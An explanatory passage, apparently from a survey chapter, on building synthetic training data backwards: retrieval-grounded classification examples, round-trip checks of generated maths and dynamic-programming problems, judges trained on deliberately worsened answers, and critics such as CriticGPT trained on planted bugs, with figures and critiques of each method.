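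Their remedy is to give the model a different document each time. They start with a small set of real labelled examples, 50 per class, or 100 if there are only two classes. A search program uses each example to find similar documents in a large collection, skipping any that are almost identical to it. The model then rewrites each document to fit the example's label. For example, a news article becomes a mocking attack on the politicians it mentions, and a product listing becomes a customer review.

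For example, an electronics review generated without a document described the writer as "a very happy customer of this company" and praised an unnamed product for being fast. A review generated with the listing for a laptop microphone mentioned the right-angled shape and flat frequency response, and included a complaint about distortion when the user moved around. The model invented the complaint, but that doesn't matter if the label is only "electronics".

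Across six classification tasks, this method produced text that was more varied and closer to human writing than text from prompting alone, and classifiers trained on it were more accurate. The method also usually gave better classifiers than six earlier ways of generating such data.

Retrieval adds variety but does not make the labels more reliable. Each label is what the developer asked the model to write, and the method doesn't check whether the model wrote it. Divekar and Durrett rate it as easy to turn an article into a story on a given topic, but hard to write a funny question about a product. If the question isn't funny, it still goes into the training set labelled as humour.

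The wording of the prompt can also make the task too easy. Divekar and Durrett describe each label in vivid terms so that the classes are easier to tell apart. This helps a classifier learn the difference. But real political bias often lies in what an article leaves out, and a classifier trained on open mockery may miss it.

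## How can one check that a written input matches its output?

A developer can check a machine-written input by solving it, running it as code or asking another model to judge it. But these checks can wrongly accept or reject an input-output pair.

Both happened in an experiment in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024). They wanted extra training data for grade-school maths, so they trained small models on existing questions and worked solutions. One model wrote new solutions, and another wrote a question to fit each solution. A third model, the student, then answered each question 20 times. For most of the pairs, more than 50,000, none of the student's 20 answers was the intended one.

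The researchers kept pairs for which the student found the intended answer about half the time, reasoning that these questions were neither too easy nor likely to be faulty. Adding these pairs to the original training data lowered test accuracy from 41% to between 34% and 38%. Accuracy fell further as they accepted a wider range of success rates.

One faulty question describes 100 musicians on a skiing trip, of whom 40% are beginners, 30% are intermediate and 50% are advanced, and asks how many people went. The intended solution adds 40, 30 and 50 to get 120, although the question already gives the total as 100 and the percentages add up to more than 100%. The student also answered 120 in 47% of its tries, so the pair looked good. Havrilla and colleagues think the models made the same mistake because they had learned from similar data.

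### Bad questions and hard questions

When a solver fails to recover an answer, either the question is faulty or the solver isn't good enough, and 20 failed tries don't show which. A solver that gets a sound but hard question right 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 tries (0.95²⁰). If it succeeds 1% of the time, the chance is 82%. Discarding every question the solver never gets right therefore removes many of the hardest sound ones, which may be the most useful for training.

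*Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* gives a sound question that models often get wrong. A warehouse has an "end-of-period capacity" of three units, and customers take one or two units in each period. Since at least one unit always leaves, the warehouse can start a period with four units. Most of the leading models tested missed this, so a round-trip check using one of them could easily reject the problem.

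### Four ways to check a pair

The main checks catch different errors and lose different good examples:

| Check | Errors it can catch | Good pairs it may discard |
|---|---|---|
| Run code or an exact solver | Crashes, impossible values, wrong calculations | Problems that take too long to run, or that come with a faulty test |
| Solve the written input and compare answers | Missing or altered details that change the answer | Problems too hard for the solver |
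| Compare several solvers | One solver's slips, and wording that solvers read differently | Problems that only the best solver gets right |
| Ask a separate model whether the pair fits | Irrelevant requests, incomplete answers | Unusual pairs, or facts the model doesn't know |

Running code is the most reliable check, but it tests only the formal version of a problem. If the code charges a shop for storage every day and the text describes a weekly charge, the code will still run without error. A round-trip check can catch this mismatch because the solver works from the text.

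A developer who uses several solvers has to decide how many must reach the intended answer. Suppose three solvers work independently, and each has an 80% chance of reaching it when the problem is sound and a 10% chance when the problem is faulty. Requiring all three to reach it keeps 51% of sound problems and 0.1% of faulty ones. Requiring only one keeps 99% of sound problems but 27% of faulty ones. If the solvers tend to make the same mistakes, requiring all three will keep more than 0.1% of faulty problems.

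### A pipeline that starts from working code

The dynamic-programming pipeline, which generates problems about planning a series of decisions, combines several of these checks. The researchers began with 91 textbook problems and correct solutions written as code. They then generated new problems backwards:

1. Change some numbers in the code, such as the costs or the number of periods, but keep its structure. Run it to get the new answer, and discard it if it crashes or gives a meaningless result.
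2. Have GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, turn the code into a written problem set in one of more than 400 scenarios, such as scheduling coal plants. The model doesn't see the original textbook wording.
3. Have GPT-4o solve the written problem in five roles, including a professor and a student. Keep each solution whose code gives the same answer as the code from step 1.
4. When a solution fails, show GPT-4o its own code beside the correct code. Ask it to find the differences and revise its reasoning, then solve the problem again from the revised reasoning. Repeat this up to six times.

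In step 4, a model that has seen the correct code could invent reasoning to justify that code even if the written problem is faulty. Making it revise its reasoning before it writes new code reduces this risk, though the revised reasoning may still contain hints from the correct code. The step recovered about 21% of the problems that had failed in all five roles.

The pipeline may still discard about 30% of the sound problems it generates, if they are about as difficult as the 91 textbook problems. Those were all sound, but GPT-4o had solved only about 70% of them by the sixth round of reflection, where the pipeline stops, and about a quarter remained unsolved after nine.

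The pipeline also generated problems forwards by adapting a textbook problem to a new setting and then solving it. These problems have no known answer, so the pipeline kept the solutions that agreed with the majority of the five roles. The final training set had about 70,000 forward examples, 34,000 backward examples that passed on the first attempt and 8,000 that passed after reflection.

The researchers compared the two kinds of data by training a seven-billion-parameter model on sets of 1,000 to 32,000 examples. Backward data worked better in small amounts because its answers were more reliable. Its benefits then levelled off, probably because every backward problem has the same structure as one of the original 91. Forward data became more useful as the amount grew, and an equal mixture eventually worked better than either kind alone.

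They also varied the mixture while keeping the total at 16,000 examples. These are the scores, averaging accuracy on easy and hard test problems:

| Share of forward data | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.4 | 26.1 | 35.2 |
| 50% | 25.6 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| 90% | 20.5 | 26.7 | 32.9 |

The test had only 42 hard problems, so small differences mean little, but balanced mixtures did better at all three sizes.

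Training on the full dataset raised the smallest model's accuracy on all 132 test problems from 9.1% to 34.1%. Reinforcement learning, mostly on the recovered problems, then raised it to 58.3%. GPT-4o, which had written and checked the training data, scored 38.6%. A model can therefore outperform the one that made its training data, at least when the answers come from working code and further training rewards correct results.

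Matching answers do not guarantee sound reasoning. The researchers inspected correct answers to the test problems and found that 2.4% of GPT-4o's and 8.0% of the trained model's came from an incorrect formulation of the problem. A check that compares only the final number would accept these solutions.

### When there is no single right answer

Essays and summaries have no final number to compare. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated data for the humanities and social sciences by having a language model write a request for each web document. To check the request, a model answers it and compares the answer with the document. The pair passes if the main points match and the request includes the essential information without mentioning a source document.

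Adding this check raised a trained model's average score across eight groups of benchmarks from 51.3 to 55.2. About 60% of the gain came from one group, which tests how well models handle long texts, and scores in two groups fell slightly. The checked version also appears to have been trained on the model's answers. If the unchecked version was trained on the original documents, part of the gain may come from that difference rather than from the check.

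This kind of check can reject good pairs. An essay about grief is a reasonable answer to "write a short essay about grief", but a model given the same request will probably write an essay that makes different points. A request is more likely to pass if it lists the points to cover, so the surviving requests may be more detailed than what people usually write. Peng and colleagues ask for such detail from the start. Their requests average 253 tokens, compared with 120 in their version of the reverse-instruction method.

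In a final step, the model answers each request again using the document as context, which raised the average to 57.8. The new answers follow the requests more closely, but they are no longer the original human text.

Shen and colleagues use a looser comparison in CYCLE-INSTRUCT, where one model writes answers and another writes questions. Each generated text goes through the opposite model to reconstruct the original. A program measures how far the reconstruction is from the original in meaning and drops the worst 5% within each group of similar texts. The averages for models trained with and without this filter were close:

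| Source of the text | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca–GPT4 instructions | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Dolly instructions | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| Medical questions | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Chat logs | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| How-to articles | 50.6 | 51.1 |

The filter removes 5% whether the data contain many bad pairs or hardly any. A small difference in meaning can also hide a serious error, such as a wrong date.

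Even a well-matched pair may not be useful for training. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate how well generated questions and answers matched. On Dolly, one set of pairs made by ordinary back-translation averaged 9.2 out of 10, yet training on it lowered the model's benchmark average from 47.1 to 45.6. They think the generated requests were too generic and had lost the specific tasks in the originals, such as sorting items into categories. Higher ratings generally went with better results across methods on the same data, but they compared only seven methods.

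Improving the construction step may help more than filtering its results. *Paired by the Teacher* (Lu, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) starts with real documents and real summaries that do not belong together. A large model, the teacher, condenses each document into an outline, and a smaller model learns to turn outlines back into documents. The teacher then writes a plausible outline for each summary, and the smaller model expands that outline into a document to pair with the summary.

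The smaller model was trained on real documents, so its text resembles the documents a summariser will be given in use. On a set of news articles, summarisers trained on these pairs scored 29.4 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with human summaries. Those trained on real pairs scored 32.6, and those trained on documents that GPT-4o mini wrote directly from the summaries scored 16.4. Across five datasets, the method came within 1.2 points of real pairs on average and closed 82% of the gap between the best earlier synthetic data and real pairs.

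Lu and colleagues also generated five candidates for each pair, had GPT-4o mini remove inconsistent ones, and used another model to choose the best. For the direct method, this raised the score only from 16.4 to 16.9. For their own method, it lowered the score from 29.4 to 28.6 and took five times as much of the teacher's computing time.

A GPT-4 judge rated the method's summaries 3.43 on average with the filter and 3.22 without it. It rated summaries from a model trained on real pairs lower still, at 3.01. The filter may have improved qualities that word overlap doesn't measure, or it may have selected text that language models tend to like.

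### Building a hard problem from easy steps

Checking a problem as a whole limits the data to problems that an available solver can handle. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) avoid this limit in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* with CHASE, a method that checks each part of a problem as it is built.

For maths, CHASE starts with a simple problem whose answer is known, for example that Jack has 4 pens. A model adds a new step, such as Jill having three times as many pens as Jack, and a new question about Jill, whose answer is 12. The combined problem leaves out the intermediate answer of 4, so a solver has to work it out. The process repeats, using each new answer in the next step.

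Several different models separately check each new step, using the previous answer. If any model's answer differs from the intended result, the program discards the step and tries another. This may lose some good steps, but replacing a step wastes less work than discarding a whole problem.

A problem made of easy steps can still be hard to solve. If a solver gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all ten steps of a ten-step problem right only about 60% of the time. The model that wrote the problem could therefore fail to solve it, even though it handled every step correctly when building it.

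Patel and colleagues built separate tests of maths, programming and finding answers in long documents. The best of the 15 models they tested scored about 40–60%. When they instead asked a model to make existing problems harder, the new problems contained many errors and were easier to solve. This supports their claim that building up from a solution can produce problems that are difficult even for the model writing them.

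Some low scores may still reflect faulty problems, because small errors also accumulate during construction. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong, about 10% of ten-step problems will contain at least one wrong step.

### When the writer and the checker make the same mistake

A round-trip check is weakest when the same model writes and solves the problem, because the model may write something misleading and then misread it in a way that restores the original answer. In the earlier example, a language model misunderstood a database relation and reversed the direction of flow between a brook and a river. If the same model then extracted the fact from its own sentence, the same misunderstanding could lead it back to the original database entry, and the check would pass even though the sentence was false.

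Suppose 200 of 1,000 generated pairs are faulty, and a solver confirms 80% of the sound ones. If the solver makes different mistakes from the writer, it might confirm only 2% of the faulty pairs, so the developer would accept 640 sound pairs and 4 faulty ones. But if it reproduced the writer's mistakes 47% of the time, as the student did on the skiing question, the developer would accept 94 faulty pairs, or 13% of all accepted pairs. Running the same solver more times would give a more precise estimate of the 47% but would not reveal that the answer was wrong.

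Checking with a different model helps only if that model makes different mistakes. Havrilla and colleagues suggest using separate models for writing and checking, or a larger model that can recognise impossible questions. CHASE uses several models, but models trained on similar text may still share misconceptions. Peng and colleagues used one model throughout their pipeline and acknowledge that this may introduce bias.

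The dynamic-programming pipeline also relies on one model to write and solve its problems, but its intended answers come from running code adapted from correct textbook solutions. This prevents the kind of error in the skiing question, where the intended answer was wrong. The text can still be misleading, though. GPT-4o could write "capacity" where the code uses end-of-period capacity, then read the word as end-of-period capacity when it solves the problem. Its answer would match the code's, but a person reading the problem could reasonably get a different one.

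People can inspect a random sample of accepted pairs to look for shared mistakes, and inspect rejected pairs to look for good examples that were wrongly discarded. Even if they find no faulty pairs among 100 accepted ones, up to about 3% of all accepted pairs could still be faulty, at the 95% confidence level.

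## How are judges trained on answers made worse on purpose?

A judge outputs a verdict, such as "the first answer is better". To generate a judge's training data backwards, a developer chooses the verdict first and then builds a pair of answers to fit it, usually by making one answer worse. The result is a *preference pair*, two answers to the same request with a label marking the better one.

The forward method is to sample two answers and ask people which they prefer. This is slow, and the answers are often so close that the choice is a matter of taste. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, report that human raters agreed only 66% and 63% of the time in two widely used datasets, where random choices would give 50%. Zeng and colleagues rejected one pair in which the request was for a yes-or-no question and the answers were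 "Did you have lunch today?" and "Did you attend the meeting?" The dataset listed the first as better. Deliberately changing one answer to make it worse avoids ties like this, as long as the change works.

### Answering a different request

In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (August 2024), Wang, Kulikov and colleagues trained a judge without any human preference labels. To get a worse answer to a request, they had a model answer a different one.

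Suppose the original request x is "How long should I boil an egg for a soft yolk?" A language model answers about six minutes. The model then writes a related request x′, such as "How long should I boil an egg for a firm yolk?", and answers it as well as it can, giving about eleven minutes. The second answer is clear and correct for x′, but it is a bad answer to x. The judge trains on the soft-yolk request and both answers, with the six-minute answer labeled as better.

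The full procedure has five steps:

1. Collect requests that people have sent to a chatbot. Wang and colleagues used a language model to sort them by type and kept 20,582 that called for reasoning.
2. For each request, have a model write the good answer, the related request and the answer to the related request. Put the two answers in random order.
3. Have the current judge assess each pair 15 times, writing out its reasons before each verdict.
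4. Keep one judgment, chosen at random from those whose verdict matches the label. If none of the 15 matches, discard the pair.
5. Train a language model to write the judgments that remain. Use this new judge in step 3 and repeat.

Mixtral, an open model, wrote the answers and the first round of judgments. Each round trained the judge afresh from the original Llama-3-70B-Instruct. As the judge improves, it gets more pairs right, so pairs that were too hard in one round can enter the training data in the next.

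The label is right only if the answer to x′ is a worse answer to x. The prompt tells the model to write a related request and an answer that would not suit the original, but the model may fail to do this. One published training example starts with the request "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both answers do the same calculation and arrive at 35%, but one calls the result a percentage difference and the other a percentage increase. The judgment kept for training prefers the first because it uses "the more specific term". If anything, the second is more precise, because 35% is the increase measured from 12,000. This example therefore trained the judge to justify a preference between two nearly equal answers.

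Step 4 does little to remove such pairs. If the judge picks at random, at least one of its 15 verdicts will almost certainly match the label. Even if the label is wrong and the judge picks the other answer 90% of the time, the chance of at least one match is 79% (1 − 0.9¹⁵, treating the attempts as independent). The judge would then train on the reasoning it gave for one of its rare mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model directly for a bad answer to x. After one round of training, this scored 80.7 on the main test, compared with 83.8 for the related-request method. Zeng and colleagues had already asked GPT-4 for answers that looked helpful but weren't, and most of the answers it gave were either correct or obviously wrong. For instance, it explained that 4/16 equals 1/4 because the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. An answer to a related request is an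 honest attempt to meet that request, so it is less likely to contain signs of deliberate sabotage, which would leak the label.

### Constructed pairs against human labels

The main test was RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one, and a judge's score is the percentage of items on which it picks the better answer. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 examples rated by people. They used the human ratings instead of the constructed labels to decide which judgments to keep.

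| Training | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed pairs, one round | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Constructed pairs, five rounds | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
| Human labels, one round | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Human labels, four rounds | 87.0 | 94.1 | 77.2 | 91.6 | 85.1 |

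Wang and colleagues first compare a score of 88.3 for constructed pairs with 85.6 for human labels, but the first figure comes from five rounds of training and the second from one. After one round of each, human labels scored higher. After four rounds of each, constructed pairs scored 87.7 and human labels 87.0. The two kinds of data worked about equally well overall, which is still a strong result for labels that nobody had to provide. Human labels remained better for judging reasoning.

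The method also depends on earlier human work. People wrote the requests, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the starting model must already be capable and reasonably in line with human preferences.

The gains were smaller on tests that compare the judge with people's opinions of ordinary answers. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, agreement with human raters rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%, all in the first round. There may have been little room to improve, since the raters often disagreed with each other and GPT-4 scored 79.1%. On held-out examples from HelpSteer2, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0%.

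Shuffling the answers did not fully remove the judge's position bias. The final version scored 91.1 on RewardBench when the better answer always came second and 85.5 when it always came first.

### Did the test resemble the training data?

The largest gain was on Chat Hard, where the score rose by 25 points. Lambert and colleagues took 419 of its 456 items from LLMBar, the test that Zeng and colleagues had built, and LLMBar's makers produced many of their bad answers in nearly the same way as Wang and colleagues:

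| How the worse answer was made | Items |
|---|---|
| A model or person answered a similar request found in the same dataset | 134 |
| GPT-4 wrote a similar request and ChatGPT answered it | 92 |
| GPT-4 wrote a deliberately unhelpful answer | 47 |
| Zeng and colleagues wrote the pair by hand | 46 |
| Taken from existing comparisons and edited | 100 |
| Taken from MT-Bench, with similar ratings for both answers | 37 |

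In the first two groups, which make up half of Chat Hard, the worse answer responds to a different request. One item asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the worse answer explains "bigger fish to fry". For the second group, Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a request "highly relevant to but different from" the original. Wang and colleagues asked for one "highly relevant but not semantically identical". A 25-point gain is about 115 items, so the 226 items in these two groups could account for all of it.

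But the resemblance cannot be the whole explanation. One round of training on human labels raised the Chat Hard score by 11 points, about as much as one round on constructed pairs. And when Wang and colleagues built related-request pairs from coding requests instead of reasoning ones, the score fell from 58.9 to 55.9, so the type of request mattered as well as the way the bad answer was made. But training on the coding pairs raised the safety score from 69.2 to 85.3, which suggests that some of the improvement on RewardBench comes from general practice at judging.

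Wang and colleagues give only one score for all of Chat Hard, so readers can't work out how much the judge improved on the other half. The 5.5-point gain on HelpSteer2 is better evidence of what the judge learned in training, because people rated those answers and nobody had made them worse on purpose.

Zeng and colleagues also read every LLMBar test item and fixed or removed faulty ones, a check the training pairs did not get. One request was for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. The worse answer gave the general formula without applying it. The supposedly better answer was 144, which is wrong, so they corrected it to 96. Otherwise, judges would have been marked right for preferring a wrong number to a correct formula. When two experts later labelled items independently, they agreed 94% of the time.

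### Judging answers about images

A judge for answers about images has to notice when a plausible description doesn't match the picture. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to a model that reads both images and text, using two ways of constructing training data.

For open-ended requests, such as captions, the model writes two descriptions of the same image. It then changes one or two details in one of them while keeping the length and style. For example, the original might describe a busy city centre with towers of 40 to 50 storeys, and the altered version a quiet suburb with buildings of 10 to 15. The unaltered description is labelled as better.

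This label can be wrong, because the altered version starts from a separate description, which may have been the more accurate of the two.

For questions with a short answer, the model answers each question 16 times. The most common answer becomes the better one, and a different answer, drawn at random, becomes the worse one. Lin and colleagues required at least five of the 16 answers to match, so the most common answer could come from less than a third of the attempts. If the model usually makes the same mistake, that mistake is labeled as the better answer, as happened with the skiing question.

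The judge then compares each pair of answers in both orders, and the pair is used for training only if the judge picks the constructed winner both times. This is stricter than accepting a pair when just one of 15 judgments matches. At first only 19% of the data passed, but by the fourth round 43% did.

Lin and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model for four rounds and tested it on two collections of answer pairs. These are its accuracies in percent:

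| Test and category | Before training | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench, general requests | 29.7 | 50.3 |
| VL-RewardBench, invented details | 30.4 | 51.4 |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 54.9 | 59.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, questions about images | 56.5 | 68.9 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, knowledge | 50.6 | 55.6 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, reasoning | 51.7 | 53.1 |
| Multimodal RewardBench, general | 59.0 | 59.1 |
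| Multimodal RewardBench, safety | 31.7 | 32.9 |

The judge improved most on categories that resemble the constructed errors, such as invented details and short questions about images, but several of these scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The average over the three VL-RewardBench categories rose from 38.3% to 53.8%. That is about level with a 90-billion-parameter Llama model (53.9%) and below GPT-4o (62.4%), though all of these models are now old.

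Safety hardly improved, and Lin and colleagues suggest this is because they constructed no biased or toxic answers. The text-only judge had improved a great deal on safety without such answers, so a developer can't rely on a judge getting better at spotting kinds of flaws that its training pairs leave out. The "general" score stayed flat, but within it, accuracy on correctness rose from 54% to 64% for one source of images and fell from 58% to 52% for another, which contains a wider variety of objects.

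Lin and colleagues also built pairs from the true answers to the short questions, which their datasets happened to include. Judges trained on these pairs did worse than those trained on the majority-answer pairs, by an average of 9.5% on questions about images and 8.6% on VL-RewardBench reasoning. This is partly because the judge agreed with the majority answers more often, so more of those pairs passed the filter. When Lin and colleagues cut the majority set to the same size, its advantage shrank but did not disappear.

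They suspect that correct verdicts often come with bad reasons. In one pair, the answers transcribed a string of digits from an image, and one had an extra zero. The judge picked the right transcription because it also described the font, without noticing the extra digit. But this can happen with majority answers too, so it doesn't explain why those worked better.

Some evidence suggests that the judge's reasons improved with training. In one example, two descriptions of a picture of a red bus disagreed on its colour, with one saying red and the other blue. The first-round judge called both accurate and chose the red one as "more detailed and engaging". By the third round, the judge rejected the blue one for getting the colour wrong. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, the later reasoning was better in 55% and the earlier reasoning in 10%.

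### Contrasting prompts and weaker models

Developers had already used less direct ways of deciding in advance which answer is better, mainly to train reward models. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) gave a language model two versions of the same prompt, one asking for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. They labelled the first response as better without reading either. For instance, when a user wanted to insult someone publicly, the harmless prompt produced a warning about the consequences, and the harmful prompt produced "By all means, please do".

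Yang and colleagues kept the two prompts as similar as possible so that differences in length or format, for example, would not reveal the label.

As an alternative, they sampled two responses from the same prompt and asked the model which was better. They trained a reward model on each kind of data and compared its choices with 2,000 human judgments. The table shows the percentage of agreement.

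| Size of the model that made the data | Quality judged | Contrasting prompts | Model labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 52.4 | 35.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 64.4 | 60.6 |
| 30 billion parameters | Harmlessness | 55.9 | 45.7 |
| 30 billion parameters | Helpfulness | 66.7 | 66.2 |

Contrasting prompts did better each time, but agreement of 52% or 56% on harmlessness is barely better than guessing. The prompts make one response better on average, but not necessarily in every pair. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) raises this objection, noting that models can misunderstand instructions and that sampling is random. It therefore has the model score the two responses as well.

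Whether such scoring helps depends on the model. Yang and colleagues had a model relabel pairs it had made with contrasting prompts, then trained chat models on each set of labels and asked GPT-4 to compare their outputs. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred the version trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. With the 30-billion-parameter model, it did so in 36% to 55%. The smaller model could produce a difference between two responses more reliably than it could recognise one, and this gap was much smaller for the larger model. As models improve, constructing pairs may therefore have less advantage over labelling them directly, at least for differences the models can recognise.

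Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, had five combinations of model and prompt answer the same requests. They ranked the answers by which combination produced them, assuming that a larger model shown more and better examples of good conversations would give a better answer.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is often wrong for individual answers. They filtered out pairs in which the supposedly better answer was very short or began with a phrase such as "I don't know", and pairs that a separate reward model ranked the other way. The resulting reward model matched 65.2% of human choices, the same as one trained on nearly 12,000 human comparisons. Much of the label quality came from the filtering. Without the filter for length and phrases, the figure fell to 55.5%, lower than the 59.4% from always choosing the longer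 answer.

The assumption that larger models give better answers also holds only if the prompts are equally good. Against a fixed opponent, a 7-billion-parameter model with a carefully written prompt won 52 of 160 comparisons, while a 30-billion-parameter model with the standard prompt won 39.

### Constructed pairs in 2026

Recent work has mostly used constructed pairs to test judges. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes good answers in several languages, damages a copy of each, and shows the judge both versions in both orders. Because the two versions differ only in the damage, labeling the original as better is more reliable than choosing between two separately written answers. The label is valid only if the damage always lowers quality.

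*RankJudge* (2026) applies the idea to whole conversations about a document, planting one failure in one of the assistant's turns. A model generates the good and bad conversations separately, so the one meant to be good may contain an unplanned failure.

*FinRegQA-EU* (2026), which covers questions about European financial rules, combines ordinary judging with deliberate worsening. It starts with pairs on which a panel of judges agrees, then adds invented citations or text to the losing answers to make them even worse. This makes the label very likely to be right, but it also makes the better answer easier to spot. The process produced only 359 pairs, which were used to train a model that answers questions rather than a judge.

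All of these methods keep the request fixed and change an answer. *CASTLE* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), developed for Airbnb's search engine, instead starts with two real listings and chooses which should rank higher. A language model then writes a search query that the chosen listing matches better than the other. If only the chosen listing has a pool and is by the sea, the query might be "pool near beach". Neither listing has to be made worse, so the ranking model learns from the kind of listings it will rank in use.

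The guarantee depends on the listings' recorded features and on the language model's ability to write a query that separates the listings. Wei and colleagues describe the labels as having almost no false positives. People who checked 200 examples agreed with 91% to 93% of the labels, so either the label or the checker was wrong in each of the other cases.

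## How are critics trained on planted errors?

A developer who plants an error in an answer knows where it is and what is wrong, so they can reward a critic for naming the error, which is harder than giving the right verdict. A judge trained on preference pairs gets full credit for rejecting a flawed calculation even if its written reasons identify the wrong line as the error.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

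In July 2024, McAleese and colleagues described CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that they had trained to review code. They started with ChatGPT answers consisting mostly of Python and collected training data in four steps:

1. A contractor edits an answer to insert subtle bugs, then describes each one as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses each bug at least once. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
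3. The same contractor compares four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one assembled from the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rates each from 1 to 7 on several points, including whether it names the planted bug, misses other serious problems or reports false ones, and on its overall quality.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

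People still rate the critiques, and planting a bug makes this easier because a contractor who knows about the bug can tell at once whether a critique mentions it. Without a known bug, contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on ratings for unaltered code, the critics did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. They suspect the raters' disagreement produced a poor reward model.

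### Finding more bugs and inventing more

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on held-out planted bugs and on natural bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT, and both caught far more than the human reviewers. A rough extrapolation suggests that matching CriticGPT just by making the model larger would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in the first stage of training. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on natural bugs.

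One example shows CriticGPT's strengths and weaknesses. ChatGPT wrote a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path started with those characters, so a file in "/safedir2" would also pass. CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also complained that the function opened files only for reading, which is not really a flaw.

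Critiques with more comments are more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include trivial or invented ones. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λn,

where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ is a number set by the developer. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique wins. With λ = 0.3 they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. The best value of λ depends on how much harm a false alarm does when raters use the critiques to label training data. McAleese and colleagues did not know this, because measuring it would have meant repeating the whole labelling process for each setting.

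Human reviewers invented far fewer problems than the models did, but they missed more. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique, they often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer false ones. On natural bugs, raters preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT's own.

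CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. McAleese and colleagues gave it ChatGPT answers that had been rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw its critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Without critiques, second raters found such a fault in only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison slightly favours CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem.

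### Planting errors automatically

Paying programmers to write bugs is expensive. In *Compression, Transduction, and Creation*, Deng, Tan and colleagues (2021) used BART, an early language model, to plant unsupported claims in summaries. They masked parts of a summary and had BART fill in the gaps without seeing the source document, so the new words count as unsupported. For example, a summary that said a company had closed three factories might now say that it had closed its London office.

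A second network then learned to label each word of a summary as supported or unsupported by the source. Averaging its predictions gives a score for the whole summary, and the individual predictions show where the errors are. These scores matched human ratings of real machine-written summaries at least as well as earlier measures did.

The labels are not completely reliable. If "Paris" is masked in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, BART will probably put it back, and the training data will mark a correct word as unsupported. The untouched words are labeled as supported, which is right only if the original summary was faithful.

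A program can also keep adapting its errors to the critic. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to turn correct steps of maths solutions into wrong ones and another, the critic, to detect the wrong steps. To check that a change is harmful, a third model tries to finish the problem several times from the original step and from the altered one. The program keeps the pair if at least 75% of attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. The first model gets a reward when its error passes this check and the critic misses it, and the critic gets one when it catches the error.

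This check needs no human labels, but it discards any mistake that the third model sometimes fixes. It could also accept a correct step as a mistake if the third model has trouble continuing from it.

### Do critics trained on planted errors find natural ones?

The evidence is mixed on whether planted errors can teach critics to find natural ones. Chen and colleagues tested their critic on solutions in which people had marked models' natural mistakes. During training, its accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on the ProcessBench benchmark and from 71.0% to 75.8% on PRM800K. But the critic had first learned from about 21,800 critiques checked against human labels from PRM800K. The experiment therefore shows that planted errors can improve a critic that has already seen natural ones, which is easier than replacing natural errors altogether.

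Training mostly on planted bugs improved CriticGPT on natural bugs too, but less than on planted ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. Without the search over 28 candidates, it sometimes pointed out fewer natural problems than ordinary ChatGPT. Raters' preference for it also dropped from over 80% to 63% because the natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, which made the competing human critiques better.

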